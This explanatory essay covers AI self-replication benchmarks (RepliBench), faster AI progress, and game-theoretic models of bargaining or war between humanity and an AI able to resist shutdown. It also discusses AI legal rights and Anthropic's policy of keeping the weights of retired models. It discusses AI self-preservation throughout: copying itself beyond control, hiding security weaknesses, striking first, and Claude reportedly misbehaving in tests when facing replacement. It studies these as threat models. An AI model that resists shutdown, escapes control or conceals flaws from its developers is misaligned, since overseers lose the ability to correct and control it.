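The UK AI Security Institute uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself. The tests cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

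These tasks are simplified, and some use simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. In reality, an AI would also have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages and only one attempt, it would succeed about 13% of the time, even with nobody trying to stop it.

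The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed at replicating themselves in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously. According to the Institute, a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to combine them. Low scores are therefore better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. The results are more than a year old, and developers have since released much more capable models.

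An AI that copied itself would still need someone to pay for its computers, and people could look for and delete the copies. The copies would be harder to remove if they helped each other. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might operate outside their developers' computers in persistent networks that are difficult to contain.

### Less time to respond

An intelligence explosion would give people less time to notice that an AI could protect itself and to respond. Suppose a safety review takes three months. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the field would advance during the review by as much as it now does in two and a half years, and the review would describe a system that was long out of date.

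Ord argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. AI companies could build new systems faster, but they and the rest of society might not deliberate any faster. Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. A weak AI's clumsy attempt to avoid shutdown would be a useful warning, but people might never get that warning if the next model were already good enough to succeed.

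The effect would vary between fields. Chan and colleagues expect that defenders could keep up in cybersecurity, where AI can speed up both attack and defence. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each patient.

Speed might help an AI less in the physical world. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman systems might not accelerate technology much, because experiments and new supply chains take time. An AI that could design a better robot in an afternoon would still need a factory to build it. People could also deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. Ord suggests limiting how much they may increase each month, or requiring pauses when they reach certain levels.

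### Why a deal usually beats fighting

An AI that could resist shutdown would not necessarily fight, since it might do better by negotiating. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses a model from the study of war between countries to judge when a conflict of interests would become violent.

The model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why countries fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing something worth 1 in total, such as the world's computing power. If they fought, the winner would take everything. The AI would win with probability 0.3, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The expected results of fighting are:

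- AI: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- Humans: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

The AI prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.2 to fighting. Humans prefer any deal that leaves them more than 0.6, which means giving the AI less than 0.4. Any split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. In general, if the AI wins with probability *p*, and fighting reduces the AI's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and humans' by *c*<sub>H</sub>, both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>H</sub>.

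The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so anything that makes fighting more expensive makes a deal easier to find. If the AI depended so heavily on human-run power stations that fighting would cost it 0.3, it would prefer any share above zero to a fight. (In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fixed proportion of the resources, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.)

Goldstein nevertheless thinks there is a significant risk of war, because an AI and humans might disagree about who would win. Suppose humans still put the AI's chance of winning at 0.3, but the AI puts it at 0.6. The AI now wants at least 0.5, and humans will give it at most 0.4, so no deal satisfies both. Such a mistake is plausible because nobody has fought a war like this before, test scores don't show how an AI would do in a conflict, and some people might assume that machines will always be docile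 and put humans' chance of winning at 1.

The two sides could try to correct the mistake by talking, but each has reasons to mislead the other. Fearon's example is Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia was confident of victory and refused to compromise, while Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than Russia believed. Japan couldn't prove this without revealing its plans and making them less likely to work. An AI that had found a weakness in its developers' security would have the same problem, because they would fix the weakness if the AI told them about it.

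### When one side is about to get stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the facts. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will soon be 0.8. Once it is stronger, it will demand at least 0.7 of what is at stake, which is 0.8 minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. Humans can foresee this, so they may prefer to fight while they still have the advantage.

To see when they would, suppose the two sides divide the resource once a year for ten years. A war now would settle the division for all ten years, so humans can expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 from fighting. If they wait, the best they can hope for is everything in the first year, followed by whatever the stronger AI leaves them in the other nine:

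| AI's chance of winning after the first year | Least the AI would then accept each year | Most humans could get by waiting | What humans expect from fighting now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6 |

In the last row, no concession the AI could make in the first year would persuade humans to wait. The AI might promise to keep accepting 0.3 a year even once it became stronger, which would give humans 7 in total, more than they could expect from fighting. Both sides would prefer that deal to war, but nobody could make the AI keep its promise.

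Fearon points out that the weakening side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack later. Humans could therefore have a reason to strike first against an AI that had no wish to harm them, and the AI could have a reason to act before they did.

The advantage of a surprise attack makes the problem worse. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.45 if it struck first, but only 0.15 if humans did. The AI will then attack unless its share is at least 0.35, and humans will attack unless its share is at most 0.25, so no deal can stop both from attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war between countries. But it could be unusually large between humans and an AI, because people can switch off an unsuspecting AI almost at once.

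The stronger side can sometimes keep the peace by giving up some of its new strength. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. He admits that an AI would probably want to improve itself, so the limit could become the main dispute between the two sides.

An off-switch causes the same difficulty, because an AI that accepts one has less power to make people keep their side of the bargain. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them.

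### What the model assumes about goals and promises

The model assumes that an AI wants something that can be divided, and that it likes a guaranteed share at least as much as a gamble for everything with the same expected result. Many goals don't fit these assumptions. For example, an AI might want to run one enormous calculation that needs half of the world's computing power. Any share between 20% and 40% would be worthless to it, but fighting would give it a 30% chance of success. An AI that could do everything it wanted with 1% of the computing power would be easy to satisfy, as long as it trusted people not to switch it off later. An AI built to accept shutdown might have nothing to bargain about.

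Goldstein also assumes that the AI is roughly as powerful as humanity. If it were certain to win with almost no losses, it would demand nearly everything, and no threat from humans would matter. He compares this to people stepping on anthills. In that case only the AI's goals could protect people, so his model can't show that peace with a true superintelligence would be safe.

Promises are the other weak point. No court can force countries to keep theirs, but countries have treaties, long experience of each other and allies who may punish cheating. An AI and humanity would have less to rely on. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, but it is about AIs bargaining with each other. Even if an AI could prove that it would keep its word, people might not be able to prove the same to the AI. Humanity also doesn't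 act as a single group, so a promise from one company doesn't bind its competitors or the next government.

Goldstein thinks that fighting, if it began, could be hard to limit. Countries at war often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He therefore suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. But that would also give a possible enemy a secure base, which seems a large risk to take to make a war less destructive. Fearon thinks a small number of countries would probably manage to coordinate if they could talk to each other and coordination were the only problem. An AI and humans could also talk, so they might be able to agree on limits without a border.

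### Would rights for AI make peace more likely?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein argue that the law should give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and their goals can conflict with the public's. The proposal doesn't depend on AI being conscious, and it doesn't include a right to vote.

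Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If 40% of its goals overlapped with its owner's and 80% of a replacement's did, the owner would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI would know this and have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to act quickly. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which attacking is the better choice for each side.

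Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI a right not to be shut down wouldn't be a solution by itself, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more powerful. The right would also make the AI better off only by making people worse off, so in many cases it would not be enough to prevent a conflict.

Trade benefits both sides. People might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, and then keep trading. A court could enforce each contract, whereas nobody would be left to enforce an agreement not to destroy each other. Fighting would also mean losing future trade. If trade were worth 0.2 a year to each side, the yearly loss from fighting would rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the range of possible deals would widen from 0.2–0.4 to 0–0.6. In the last row of the table, humans could then expect 4 from fighting and up to 5.5 from waiting.

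This works only if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can continue even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour doing research and needs a repair that would take it an hour. It would do better by paying a person $50 for the repair and continuing its research. But if it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would give the repair to the copy. The argument therefore depends on computing power staying scarce, and cheaper AI would weaken it.

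Another objection is that an AI could spend its earnings on more computers and become more powerful, which would bring back the problem in the last row. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it seems, because the same rights would give the AI more reason to keep the peace. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has little reason to fear a fine, but they add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence.

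Their reply is more convincing for an AI weak enough for a court to punish than during an intelligence explosion, when an AI might soon be strong enough to ignore the court. The rights would probably also limit the off-switch in practice, because property is of little use to an AI whose owner can delete it at any moment. Granting the rights too early could mean giving up some control over systems that had no interest in surviving.

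### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it has released to the public. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that Claude had misbehaved in tests when it faced replacement. A model may have less reason to resist retirement if it won't be deleted.

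The promise would help most with an AI that cared about its weights, and would do little for one that wanted to finish a task, because stored weights can't work on it. For the promise to reassure an AI that worried about deletion, the AI would also have to believe that Anthropic would survive and that no later owner or government would delete the weights.

Models might learn from the policy, as they might from Claude's constitution, that deletion is a serious matter. Storing a dangerous model also carries a risk, since somebody could steal or restart it. But people can keep a model's file and still switch off the system that runs it, so Anthropic's promise takes away much less of their control than a right against shutdown would.
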